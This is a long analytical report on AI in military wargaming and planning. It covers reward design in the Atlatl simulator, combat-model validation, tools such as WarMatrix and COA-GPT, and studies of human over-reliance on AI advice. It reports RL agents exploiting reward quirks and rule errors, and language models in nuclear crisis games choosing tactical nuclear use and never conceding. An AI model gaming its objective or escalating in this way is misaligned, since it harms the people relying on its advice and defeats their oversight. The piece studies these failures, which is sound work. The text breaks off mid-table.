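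On an Atlatl board with one city, a side earns 24 points per phase for holding the city and 100 for destroying a full-strength enemy unit. Holding the city for 4.2 phases, or just over two full turns, is therefore worth as much as destroying a unit. Capturing the city from the enemy is worth even more, because it also stops the enemy from earning 24 points per phase, and this makes up for the loss of a whole unit in 2.1 phases. A side that takes a neutral city halfway through a 40-phase game and keeps it earns 480 points, so sacrificing four of its nine units to take the city would still improve its score.

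This exchange rate is a value judgement. A commander might accept heavy losses for a city with the only bridge over a river and none for a town of no military use. Black and Darken explain that cities in Atlatl represent all operations to seize and hold something, so the city with the bridge and the useless town earn the same points. The rate also depends on how many cities are on the map. When there are two, each earns 12 points per phase, half what a single city would earn.

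Damage counts equally whichever side suffers it, so a battle in which each side loses five units scores the same as one in which nobody gets hurt. Few governments would consider those outcomes equally good. A unit that falls below half strength also counts as a total loss, because the enemy receives its remaining points. Reducing a fresh unit from 100 to 60 counts as a loss of 40 points for its side, but the next 11 points of damage count as a loss of another 60 because they take the unit below half strength.

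Users can easily change these numbers, as Black and Darken point out. A staff could train separate agents with the city worth 12, 24 and 48 points per phase. If all three produce the same plan, the staff doesn't need to agree on the city's exact value. If the plan changes somewhere between 24 and 48, the recommendation depends on how much the city is worth, but the commander will know this only if somebody tells them that the number exists.

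### Losses that cost nothing at the time

The reward that trains the agent differs from the game score. For an agent that moves individual units, Black's general-purpose reward resembles the one for his managers, without the penalty for choosing the same area:

max(change in score, 0) × S/S₀ + B

S/S₀ is again the surviving share of the side's strength, and B is the end-of-game bonus.

Suppose blue starts with three units, or 300 strength points, and neither side holds a city. In one step, blue inflicts 40 points of damage and suffers 60. The score falls by 20, but the reward is zero, the same as if blue had done nothing. The loss only affects later rewards, because the formula now multiplies blue's gains by 240/300, or 0.8. If blue's next gain is 100 points and comes ten steps later, the agent receives 80 instead of 100. With Black's discount factor of 0.93, the missing 20 points are worth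 about 10 at the time of the exchange. If blue gains nothing more before the game ends, losing a fifth of its force doesn't lower the agent's total reward.

The agent can even receive a positive reward for an exchange it loses. The program calculates the reward after each unit's move, and red's reply presumably falls within the step of the last blue unit to move. If each of the three blue units inflicts 20 points of damage and red then inflicts 100, the score falls by 40. The agent still receives 40 points of reward, because the first two attacks earn 20 points each and the formula raises the third step's result from −80 to zero.

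Black tests his agents on the game score, so an agent that traded badly in this way would score poorly in his tests. The problem would be harder to notice in an adviser that ranked plans by the agent's own value estimates, because those estimates predict the training reward. The staff would have to score each plan separately, preferably with a measure the commander had chosen.

Black says that the 25-point bonus discourages units from moving into the enemy's range on the last turn. But the formula as printed adds the bonus however the game ends, so it is hard to see why it would have this effect.

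### What the score leaves out

Units have no value after the simulation's final phase, so an agent has reason to sacrifice them for even a few more points. A real force usually has to fight again, and it may also need enough strength left to deter a second enemy or hold what it has just won.

Atlatl has no civilians. Its rules halve the damage to infantry in a city, so an agent gains both points and protection by fighting in cities. In a real war, fighting there would endanger the most civilians. The score also stays the same if an attack draws another country into the war, or if it destroys the army of a government that the winner needs as a negotiating partner.

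A designer could add a penalty for civilian deaths, but would then have to decide how many deaths avoided would justify a day's delay. A penalty for escalation would also require a model of how other governments react, which is much harder to build than a rule for damage. The objective can matter a great deal. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a few trial games in which language models playing two nuclear powers avoided war until the researchers told one side to settle a border dispute on its own terms.

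Counting casualties is a common alternative to Atlatl's mixed score. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) compares a trained commander with a rule-based one in OpSim, a military simulator. Over 100 runs, the trained commander reduced average blue casualties from about 4 to 0.4 and raised red casualties from 5.4 to 8.4. It did this by fighting with its Abrams tanks and Bradley vehicles while keeping vulnerable units out of contact. Officers would recognise these tactics as sensible, which is some reason to trust the result. But casualty counts alone don't show whether blue took its objective or how long it needed.

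### Plans that exploit the rules

Even if the score were exactly right, the best plan in the simulation might depend on an error in the simulation's rules. An early case comes from *Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron*, a hobby game in which players design fleets of warships within a budget of a trillion credits. Metz, in *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense*, describes a July 1981 tournament in San Mateo, California, with several hundred players and rules that filled several printed volumes.

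Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, entered a game tournament with a fleet he had designed with his program Eurisko. The program generated designs and tested them against each other in simulated combat. *Professor Lenat and EURISKO’s Winning Fleet* quotes an account by the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, who wrote that the other contestants laughed at the strange fleet and then lost to it in every round. Lenat said that nobody connected with the program had ever played the game.

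The fleet had 96 ships, according to a listing posted on a Traveller forum (collins355, *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*), and 75 of them were identical missile ships with hulls made from asteroids. Retellings have embellished the story, and *Note to Self* (Hobby Pages, 2025) warns that it is becoming folklore. A more reliable source is *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft of rule changes written within months of the event. It reports that "Rocks" with nuclear missiles had won tournaments, when many people had expected large wedge-shaped warships to win. Some games had also run for more than 400 turns without a result.

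Eurisko's fleet won fairly under the printed rules. Housman concluded that the rules needed rebalancing, which was a reasonable response for a game. A military staff would face a harder decision, because dismissing every surprising plan as an error would throw away the original ideas that proponents hope to get from AI.

A search over many plans tends to find a simulation's errors even if nobody is trying to exploit them. Suppose a simulation scores 1,000 plans that would all do equally well in a real battle, and errors in its rules raise or lower each plan's score independently, typically by 10 points. The highest-scoring plan would score about 32 points above average, entirely because of those errors. With three plans, the best would score about 8 points above average.

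If the plans' real quality also varies by about 10 points, the top plan out of 1,000 will appear about 46 points above average but will really be about 23 points above it. The search is still worth doing because it finds a better plan than a random choice would, but the plan's real advantage is only half of what the simulation predicted. The shortfall in points grows as the search widens, and an agent that learns from millions of moves searches very widely.

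Atlatl has some rules that an agent could exploit. A unit can walk through a town and keep earning points for it after leaving. Because combat has no randomness, an agent can also rely on a unit surviving an attack with 51 strength points, when it would drop out of the game at 49. In a real battle, a plan with such a small margin would often fail.

A staff can check for this kind of dependence by changing the suspicious rule. If the plan still wins when a side needs a garrison to keep a city, the quirk doesn't explain its success. But it is hard to know which rule to suspect in a simulation with thousands of them.

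### Unfamiliar enemies and situations

Black trained and tested his agents against the Pass-Agg script, whose moves Black and Darken describe as human-like, though some of its behavior is not. Because a Pass-Agg unit always attacks an adjacent enemy, an agent can put a strong unit in a city beside it and suffer only half the usual damage. An agent may also learn that a small lead in total strength makes the script's units fall back. A plan that relies on either behavior could fail badly against an enemy who waits for reinforcements.

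Training against many opponents would reduce this problem, though even the strongest Go programs kept flaws that amateurs could exploit. A real enemy could also study the adviser and change its own behaviour to mislead it.

Black's managers beat the script from starting positions they had trained on but not from new ones, and the same difficulty will arise in any real operation. He writes that machine learning can generalise to unseen conditions, but only if it has trained on similar ones. His experiments increased the size of the board and the number of units but did not add new types of unit or terrain, which he lists as a limitation.

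A trained network gives no warning when a situation is unfamiliar. Whatever a DQN agent observes, it calculates a value for every available action and picks the action with the highest value. Atlatl's observation has four layers for unit types, so a fifth type, such as an attack drone, would have no layer. An operator would have to enter the drone as the nearest existing type or retrain the agent. The first option is quicker, and the resulting recommendation would look like any other.

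### How analysts validate a combat model

Validation means checking whether a model represents the real world well enough for a particular use. Verification checks only whether the program does what its designers intended, so a simulation can pass it and still represent war badly.

Analysts usually start by checking the individual parts of a simulation. For example, they can compare its hit rates with firing-range tests of how often a gun hits a target at each distance. For small battles, they can use exercises in which lasers and sensors record who would have shot whom. These exercises provide useful evidence, though people take risks in them that they wouldn't take under real fire. For larger battles, analysts rely on historical records and on experienced officers, who judge whether the results look plausible. Officers' judgement is a weak check on an AI adviser, because the main reason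 to use one is that it might find plans officers would not expect.

Checking a simulation against past battles is less conclusive than it seems, because different models can fit the same battle. For example, the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed two rules for calculating losses during the First World War. In the *aimed-fire* rule, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. In the *area-fire* rule, they also depend on how many targets it presents, as when artillery shells a wood without seeing who is inside.

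Suppose 1,000 soldiers on side A fought 800 on side B. A destroyed B's force and had 600 soldiers left. The aimed-fire rule reproduces this result exactly if the soldiers on both sides were equally effective. The area-fire rule also reproduces it exactly if A's soldiers were twice as effective as B's. The two models then disagree about who would win if A had only 700 soldiers:

| Model | 1,000 against 800 | 700 against 800 |
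|---|---|---|
| Aimed fire, equal effectiveness | A wins with 600 left | B wins with about 387 left |
| Area fire, A twice as effective | A wins with 600 left | A wins with 300 left |

An analyst can't tell from a record of the first battle which model to use for the second. Records of more battles would help if the weapons, training and terrain were similar enough for a fair comparison.

In Atlatl, the damage from an attack depends on the attacker's strength and not on the number of defenders. This is a form of the aimed-fire rule, which strongly favours concentrating forces. An agent trained in Atlatl may therefore learn to mass its units, which would be poor advice against an enemy whose weapons are most effective against crowded targets.

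Validation is much weaker for a whole campaign. A campaign combines many battles with supply, weather, morale and political decisions, and each campaign happened only once. Records are often incomplete, especially on the losing side, and the weapons of one war may be obsolete in the next. Errors can also accumulate. A model that overstates blue's remaining strength by 5% in each of 20 successive battles will overstate it by a factor of about 2.7 by the end. Random errors would partly cancel out, but an error in a rule that applies to every battle shifts the result in the same direction each time.

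Comparing a combat model with history tests it only on tactics that armies have used. A model could reproduce 50 conventional battles accurately and still be badly wrong about one fought in a completely new way. An AI agent that searches for high scores will move towards untested tactics if the model overrates them.

This suggests that a staff should trust a simulation most for short engagements between well-measured weapons, such as when placing air-defence radars against a known missile, and least for directing a campaign. But researchers are developing hierarchical RL mainly to extend agents to larger battles, where the models are hardest to validate.

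### The dispute over AI wargaming

Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 13)* reports that William Marcellino, a researcher at RAND, fears the distinction between wargaming and simulation is disappearing as people adopt AI. The distinction matters because the two produce different evidence. War Room (2026) quotes a visitor to the US Army War College in 1914, who wrote that officers played "to get results and experience, to profit by the very mistakes made". An AI that plays both sides can run the battle, but officers don't get to learn from their own mistakes.

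An article in War on the Rocks warns against false precision, arguing that wargamers usually don't need more precise combat results to run better games. This seems right for a game about how leaders handle a crisis, where it may hardly matter whether a missile salvo sinks one ship or two. It's less convincing for a staff choosing between two routes of attack, because the expected losses may decide the choice.

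Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play as experts do in matrix games, where players argue about what their moves would achieve. People have grudges and preferences, forget things and play for survival, while a model optimises its output for its goal. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue similarly that games between language models provide data about language models, not human behaviour.

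Both criticisms concern language models, but they apply more strongly to an RL agent trained only on hexagons and points. They are close to decisive if a staff wants to predict how a rival government would react, but much weaker if it wants to test whether a capable enemy could defeat its plan. For that test, an opponent that forgets nothing and holds no grudges may be better than a human one.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames that use language models should not inform planning without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe for its intended use. One of his reasons is that a language model may decide both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. Atlatl avoids this problem because fixed rules, which anyone can inspect, determine the result of each move. But a safety case would still be worth demanding for an RL adviser, because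 someone should have to explain why its score and rules suit the decision at hand.

Proponents reply that human wargames have many of the same weaknesses, including rules that people write and can get wrong. Wargaming Weekly reports that an Army air-defence unit built an AI tool after finding that its own wargaming methods gave unrealistic estimates of casualties and destroyed equipment. Human games are also expensive, and Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026) notes that organisers can normally afford only one or two runs with one group of players. The War on the Rocks article on AI escalation reports that most of the supposedly analytic wargames it reviewed had too few control runs and did not adequately measure statistical significance.

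A strong argument for using simulation is that the practical alternative, a tired staff playing its plan through once, also provides little evidence. A simulation also lets the staff vary its assumptions. Suppose plan A beats plan B by 4 points under the standard rules. The staff then reruns both plans under 200 versions of the rules, with different weapon ranges, hit rates and enemy tactics, which is more games than any human staff could play before an operation. If A wins in 190 versions, its advantage doesn't depend much on those assumptions. If it wins in only 110, the 4-point lead means very little.

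This test is harder with a learned agent, because one trained under the standard rules may play badly under changed ones, and a good plan might lose as a result. Retraining the agent for each of the 200 versions would remove this problem, but would take 2 billion steps at Black's usual 10 million per version. That is a lot for his experiments, but about 1% of what Ataraxos used to master Stratego.

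A wargame can also combine human players with a simulation. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, describe Global 21, a US Naval War College game with over 700 participants that ran for nine 20-hour days. A detailed simulation helped determine whether each side found and tracked certain ships, while people made the decisions and could respond to events as the simulation ran. The organisers say the game's objectives required this accuracy, but they also found that the simulation disrupted the usual turns and needed more staff, computers and space.

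Turn Zero proposes using many quick AI runs to explore how a plan might develop, followed by a few human games on the branches that matter most. This seems the most sensible division of labour, as long as the simulation isn't the only source of branches, because a model can vary only what it contains. If the model leaves out allies, for example, none of its runs will show what happens when an ally closes its ports, and the human players won't face that situation unless somebody adds the branch by hand.

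## What AI do planning staffs use now, and how does it behave?

Most of the AI tools that US and NATO staffs use or are testing for planning combine a large language model with a conventional simulation. No public account shows any of them relying on a trained reinforcement learning (RL) agent, although the US Air Force plans to add RL to its new wargaming system. The evidence on how AI behaves in planning and crisis games therefore comes mostly from language models, whose aims come from a prompt and their training text, whereas an RL agent's aims come from the score it is trained to maximise.

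### Tools in use and on trial

The U.S. Air Force first used its WarMatrix system operationally in the GE 26 wargame, which ended on 27 March 2026. The Air Force's *WarMatrix*, a slide briefing, describes a first version in which players draw on a database of 22,000 platforms and can state their intentions in ordinary language. The system checks whether a plan is physically feasible. AFSIM, a detailed military simulation, then calculates the result of every engagement, and WarMatrix logs the events so that analysts can trace them. People still make the plans, and according to the Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*, human judgement also remains central to adjudication, the step that determines what happened.

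The briefing's overview includes a component for generating courses of action, apparently using game theory and reinforcement learning. Of these tools, it comes closest to the adviser Black has in mind, but it is on the development roadmap, not in the first version. The Air Force wants to go further. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI* reports that the service asked industry for AI agents that would represent "every entity" in a game, draft courses of action for players to choose from and turn the chosen one into orders.

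The briefing also says WarMatrix cuts the time needed to develop wargames and operational plans by 70–80%, but it doesn't explain how the figure was measured. At the end of 2025 the Air Force was looking for simulations that run 10,000 times faster than real time, according to C4ISRNET's *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (2026). At that speed, six days of fighting would take 52 seconds to compute, but people would still need time to read the results. GE 26 took two weeks to play a little over six days of fighting.

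WarMatrix's language-model component is the Multi-Agent Generative Engine (MAGE), which the Naval War College also tried in its Global 21 game. Analysts uploaded data during the game, and MAGE suggested key findings. The analysts kept these separate from their own findings, then compared the two. Compton and colleagues call MAGE a "super intelligence" tool, which again means only AI, not superhuman ability. They found that the language models were good at describing the game but unreliable at analysing it. One ship might appear in the records under its hull number, a three-letter code and its name, and the evidence for a single decision might be spread across a slide, a spreadsheet and somebody's notes. The models often failed to connect these. They also had difficulty identifying which events mattered, since a decision's importance may become clear only several turns later.

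Compton and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the data and recommend a common identifier for every unit and a time-stamped record of every decision. They limit their conclusions to the tools that were available on a secure network.

Thunderforge is meant for actual headquarters. Defense One (2025) reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had hired Scale AI to build it, with Microsoft and Anduril, for the US commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Its purposes include developing campaigns and allocating resources across a theatre. Under the contract, as MeriTalk quotes it, AI agents will "simulate wargaming and planning scenarios and refine proposed courses of action". The Indo-Pacific command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, while the project was at an early stage, according to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*.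 The finished system was meant to query internal databases and run the Pentagon's own simulations. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* describes preparations to use it in Pacific Sentry, an exercise in which the command's staff faces a simulated enemy. The developers promise that the agents will always work under human oversight (The Maritime Executive's *Indo-Pacific Command Gets AI Tools for Wargaming and Operational Planning*), but this could range from approving each step to briefly checking the final plan.

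GenWar, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), uses a language model mainly to convert a planner's plain-language description of a scenario into detailed inputs for the AFSIM simulation software, which computes the outcome. APL's *GenWar Sim* claims that this lets planners, and even novices, explore many courses of action without learning the software. Language models can also act as staff advisers or enemy leaders, according to Army Times. NextGen Defense reports that APL is adapting GenWar for classified networks.

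Other tools leave out the detailed simulation. The US Army's staff college built an assistant that holds an entire exercise scenario, the relevant joint doctrine, guides to the enemy and tables of missile probabilities in its working memory (Small Wars Journal, 2026). In-Q-Tel built a prototype called *Snow Globe* for games with CIA officers. It uses language models as assistants, allies or adversaries in open-ended games (*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, 2025).

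There is little public evidence that any of these tools improves plans. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* recommends comparing staffs with and without AI in every major US wargame that uses it. Scale AI leads Thunderforge and has good reason to advertise favorable results, so its call for such trials suggests that they are not yet routine.

### How COA-GPT drafts and tests a plan

Public descriptions of most of these systems don't explain how the AI arrives at a plan. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes its method in enough detail to follow. Goecks and Waytowich, of the US Army Research Laboratory, tested the method on a scenario called TigerClaw, in which a friendly force of 16 units must cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side.

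1. A standing prompt tells the language model, a version of GPT-4, that it assists a commander. The prompt also contains short extracts from doctrine and two permitted orders. A unit can move to a point and fight whatever it meets, or it can attack a particular enemy.
2. The staff enters the mission, the coordinates of the bridges and a list of every unit with its type and position. Some versions also receive a map image.
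3. The model writes a plan with a name, a short explanation and one order for each friendly unit.
4. The program draws the plan on a map. A person comments in plain language, and the model revises it.
5. Once the person approves the plan, a modified version of StarCraft II plays it out several times. Each unit follows its original order to the end.

The score adds 10 points for each unit that crosses a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed. It subtracts 10 for each unit that retreats over a bridge and for each friendly unit lost.

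Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the method and ran each plan ten times. Without human comments, plans from the text-only version scored higher on average than RL agents from an earlier paper. Comments raised the scores further, and the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert who controlled the units with a mouse and keyboard. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so the 50 runs behind each average are closer to five independent results than to 50. With so few independent results, a 3.4% gap could easily be due to chance.

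Most of the plan also came from the human comments, and the language model turned it into orders. Goecks and Waytowich wrote the comments in advance. In the first, they directed both friendly aircraft to attack the enemy aircraft. In the second, they sent the scout alone to one bridge, split the remaining ground units into two groups and directed both groups at the enemy's artillery.

COA-GPT's win over the RL agents also depends on how the battle is scored. Its plans lost more friendly units than the RL agents did and destroyed about as many enemy units, so under the printed scoring rule, their higher totals must have come mainly from getting units across bridges. A commander who cared more about losses would have ranked the methods differently. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT lost more units because it gives each unit a single order at the start, while the RL agents and the human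 expert could react throughout the battle.

COA-GPT's great advantage is that it needs much less preparation time. The strongest RL agent had trained on 112,000 simulated battles in this one scenario, while COA-GPT wrote its plans in seconds. COA-GPT can also accept a new map or type of unit without retraining, whereas Black's learned managers struggled with such changes. But Goecks and Waytowich tested only one scenario, so they haven't shown that the plans remain good when the scenario changes.

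The simulated enemy was also weak. It held fixed positions at the crossings, flew a fixed patrol and fired when the friendly force came into range, so the simulation never tested the plans against the thinking adversary that Black wants staffs to plan against. A language model could draft plans while an RL agent plays an enemy that tries to defeat them.

### A language model as the enemy

Some researchers have instead had a language model play the enemy. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes an Arctic crisis game that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and other senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played against ChatGPT, which played Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchors in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. ChatGPT received the same incomplete information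 as the human players, along with a prompt that weighted Russia's priorities and institutions and penalised escalation. Each turn it produced one coordinated national decision, from which a gamemaster removed only obvious errors. The human players decided NATO's response by majority vote.

The model was a demanding opponent. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model responded with armed coast guard vessels, a protest at the UN, a ban on Arctic crude oil exports, staged media footage and underwater operations that Russia could deny. This split the attachés between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the public argument.

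Specialists on Russia found the model's behaviour plausible in many respects but too logical and measured. It made no nuclear threats and never responded disproportionately. Wolfe attributes this partly to the prompt's penalty for escalation and partly to the models' tendency to give reasonable, consensus answers. Attachés also noticed that the pressure rose step by step almost regardless of what NATO did. No human team played Russia under the same conditions, so the game can't show whether people would have been more realistic.

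The model also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas that Russia doesn't sell to Poland, and it justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" with a maritime safety convention that doesn't provide for one. Because the game was about a country that makes false legal claims, the attachés had no way to tell whether the legal claim was a deliberate Russian bluff or a language model's error, and the two call for different lessons.

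NATO's Joint Warfare Centre ran a separate experiment the same month, described in *From Strategy to Code* (2025). When AI played a whole wargame by itself, it produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. It followed the rules much better after the designers rewrote them in a structured format. This supports the design of WarMatrix and GenWar, in which the language model handles the conversation and a conventional simulation applies the rules.

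### Nuclear crises played by language models

The Arctic game produced an opponent that was too cautious, but most research on language models in crises has raised the worry that they escalate too readily. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reviews two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario affected them strongly, but the two groups' answers overlapped considerably.

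Both studies used models that are now old. Payne tested newer ones by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only verbal descriptions of them. Occasionally, a simulated accident replaced a side's choice with a more extreme one, and only that side knew about the accident.

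Payne reports how often each model reached four nuclear thresholds:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games, but signals include alerts and demonstrations, so this is not the rate of nuclear use. The percentages in the last column are consistent with 14 appearances per model, counting both sides of the game each model played against itself, so 7% is one case and 14% is two. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one of its two cases and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war.

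The frequent use of tactical weapons is more worrying because one or two accidents can't explain it. No model ever chose any of the eight options that made a concession, even when it was losing. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of actions.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. A safety test without a deadline would have made it look like the most restrained of the three models.

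### How much depends on the prompt

Critics can fairly object that the results of a crisis game depend on its instructions as much as on the model. Payne's scenarios put a lot of pressure on the players. Some make backing down look likely to set off a chain of defections among allies, and one side's leader has a reputation for taking risks. Models reasoned about a closing window of opportunity in every game on that theme, which Payne counts as support for a theory of rising powers. But in one of those games, Claude's reasoning cited the scenario's warning that the opportunity might not return, so the model was at least partly repeating what it had read. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of the story, because they came with particular scenarios. Because no people played these games, the results can't show that the models escalate more than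 human leaders would.

The Arctic game strengthens the objection, because a prompt that penalised escalation made the simulated Russia calmer than the specialists expected. The two experiments used different models and offered different choices, so the comparison is only suggestive. The border-dispute games in War on the Rocks are closer to a controlled test, because the peace ended only when one side's instructions changed.

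Explanations that place the cause in the model also have some support. Another article in War on the Rocks points out that language models learn from what nuclear strategists write, much of which is about threats and resolve. *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026) discusses why models tend to escalate when the stakes are open-ended. GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's open-ended games is consistent with this, because those games were open-ended only in having no deadline.

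Sensitivity to the prompt weakens any claim that a model has a fixed tendency to escalate, but it is hardly reassuring for a planning staff. Real planning requests contain objectives and deadlines, and the officer who types them in can't know which phrase will turn the model's advice from restrained to aggressive.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* raises a different objection, that governments have good reasons never to let a machine make nuclear decisions. This seems right about launch authority, but an AI adviser can still influence the decision through the options it offers. If a commander receives five plans and none includes a concession, the commander may not notice the omission.

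### What would carry over to a reinforcement-learning adviser

An RL agent trained only in a combat simulation has not learned from writing on nuclear strategy and has no reputation to protect, so Payne's percentages shouldn't be used to predict its behaviour. The wording of a request can't affect what it does, because its input is numerical. Whether it escalates depends on which actions the simulation allows and how their results are scored.

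The effect of deadlines, however, could easily appear in an RL agent. Suppose one side is losing with one turn left. A cautious move wins 5% of the time, while a gamble wins 30% of the time and otherwise destroys both sides. If a win earns 1 point and every other result earns 0, the gamble averages 0.30 points and the cautious move 0.05, so a well-trained agent gambles. If mutual destruction carries a penalty of 1 point, the gamble averages 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 points and the agent chooses the cautious move. The switch happens when the penalty reaches about 0.36 points. The agent's designer can look for that point by varying one number, which is much harder to do with the wording of a prompt. Payne's advice to test models under different time limits therefore also applies to RL agents, and the test is easy to run. A staff could give the agent the same position with 5, 10 and 20 turns left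 and see whether its plan changes.

Payne's models never conceded, though they could. An adviser trained in Atlatl would never recommend negotiating either, whatever the state of the battle, because Atlatl's units can only pass, move or attack. The lack of such a recommendation would not mean that the adviser had judged negotiation unwise.

An RL agent can't cite a convention that doesn't apply, because it can choose only from moves the simulation allows. But officers won't write their plans as lists of hexagons, so an RL adviser would probably need a language model to translate them, like the one GenWar uses with AFSIM. If an officer writes "hold the bridge until relieved" and the model encodes it as "hold the bridge for ten turns", the agent will test the wrong plan, however well it plays. A second language model might then summarise thousands of simulated battles for the commander. The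 simulation's orderly logs would prevent the confusion over ship names that hampered MAGE, but the model would still have to work out which events decided the results.

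## Would planners rely on the machine too much?

Any AI adviser will sometimes recommend a bad plan, so planners have to decide when to follow it. *Over-reliance* means following bad advice when the planner's own judgement, or a check, would have done better. Its main cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence. The opposite mistake is rejecting advice that was better than the planner's own idea. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to make this mistake despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

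### When overriding helps

Suppose an adviser picks the better of two plans in 95 out of 100 cases, while a planner working alone does so in 75. If the planner ignores the adviser and decides alone in 20 cases chosen at random, those cases produce 15 right answers (20 × 0.75) and the other 80 produce 76 (80 × 0.95). The total is 91, four fewer than the adviser would get right without the human check.

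Real planners override the adviser when they disagree with it, not at random, but disagreement alone is a poor sign that the adviser is wrong. If planner and adviser make their mistakes independently, they will disagree in 27.5 cases on average, and the adviser will be right in 23.75 of those. A planner who overrides every time is back to getting 75 cases right. One who could somehow override only in the 3.75 cases where the adviser is wrong would get 98.75 right.

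Overriding the adviser helps only where the planner is more likely to be right. Such cases probably exist, because an adviser's errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose ten of the 100 cases involve a weapon that the simulation leaves out, and the adviser is right in six of those and in 89 of the other 90. A planner who is right 75% of the time in every kind of case should ignore the adviser in those ten, which raises the expected number of correct decisions from 95 to 96.5. To do this, the planner needs only to know what the simulation leaves out, not to find the flaw in any particular plan.

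If the adviser improves to 99 right answers out of 100, careless doubt does more harm, because each random override now loses 0.24 right answers on average instead of 0.20. Blind trust does less harm on average because there are fewer errors to miss, but the remaining errors are harder to find. When the planner and the adviser disagree, the planner is now right only 3% of the time, down from 14%. These figures also treat all errors as equal, though a single missed error could lose a commander the whole force.

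### How well people use advice from AI

In laboratory studies, people are often poor at choosing which AI advice to reject. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

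Human-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task (g = −0.54), but better than either alone when the people were better (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a machine's answer. They cite a study that used the same design for several tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the pair 69%. That is the score we would expect if people had replaced a random 22% of the AI's answers with their own. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the pair 90%.

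This is awkward for proponents of AI planning, because they hope to build an adviser that plans better than the staff. If they succeed, its users will be in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews. Choosing between courses of action is also a decision task, and in decision tasks the pairs did worse than the better partner (g = −0.27). In creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but not clearly different from zero. So AI may help more with drafting plans than with choosing between them.

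Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, people with AI again did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand, so some entries may be wrong. But the two analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing. Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average predicts how a particular planning staff would do.

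### Experiments with a military task

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct.

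People with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. However, the rate counts switches to right and wrong answers alike, so it measures how readily people defer to AI, not how often they do so by mistake.

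In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the answer against a guide.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
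|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
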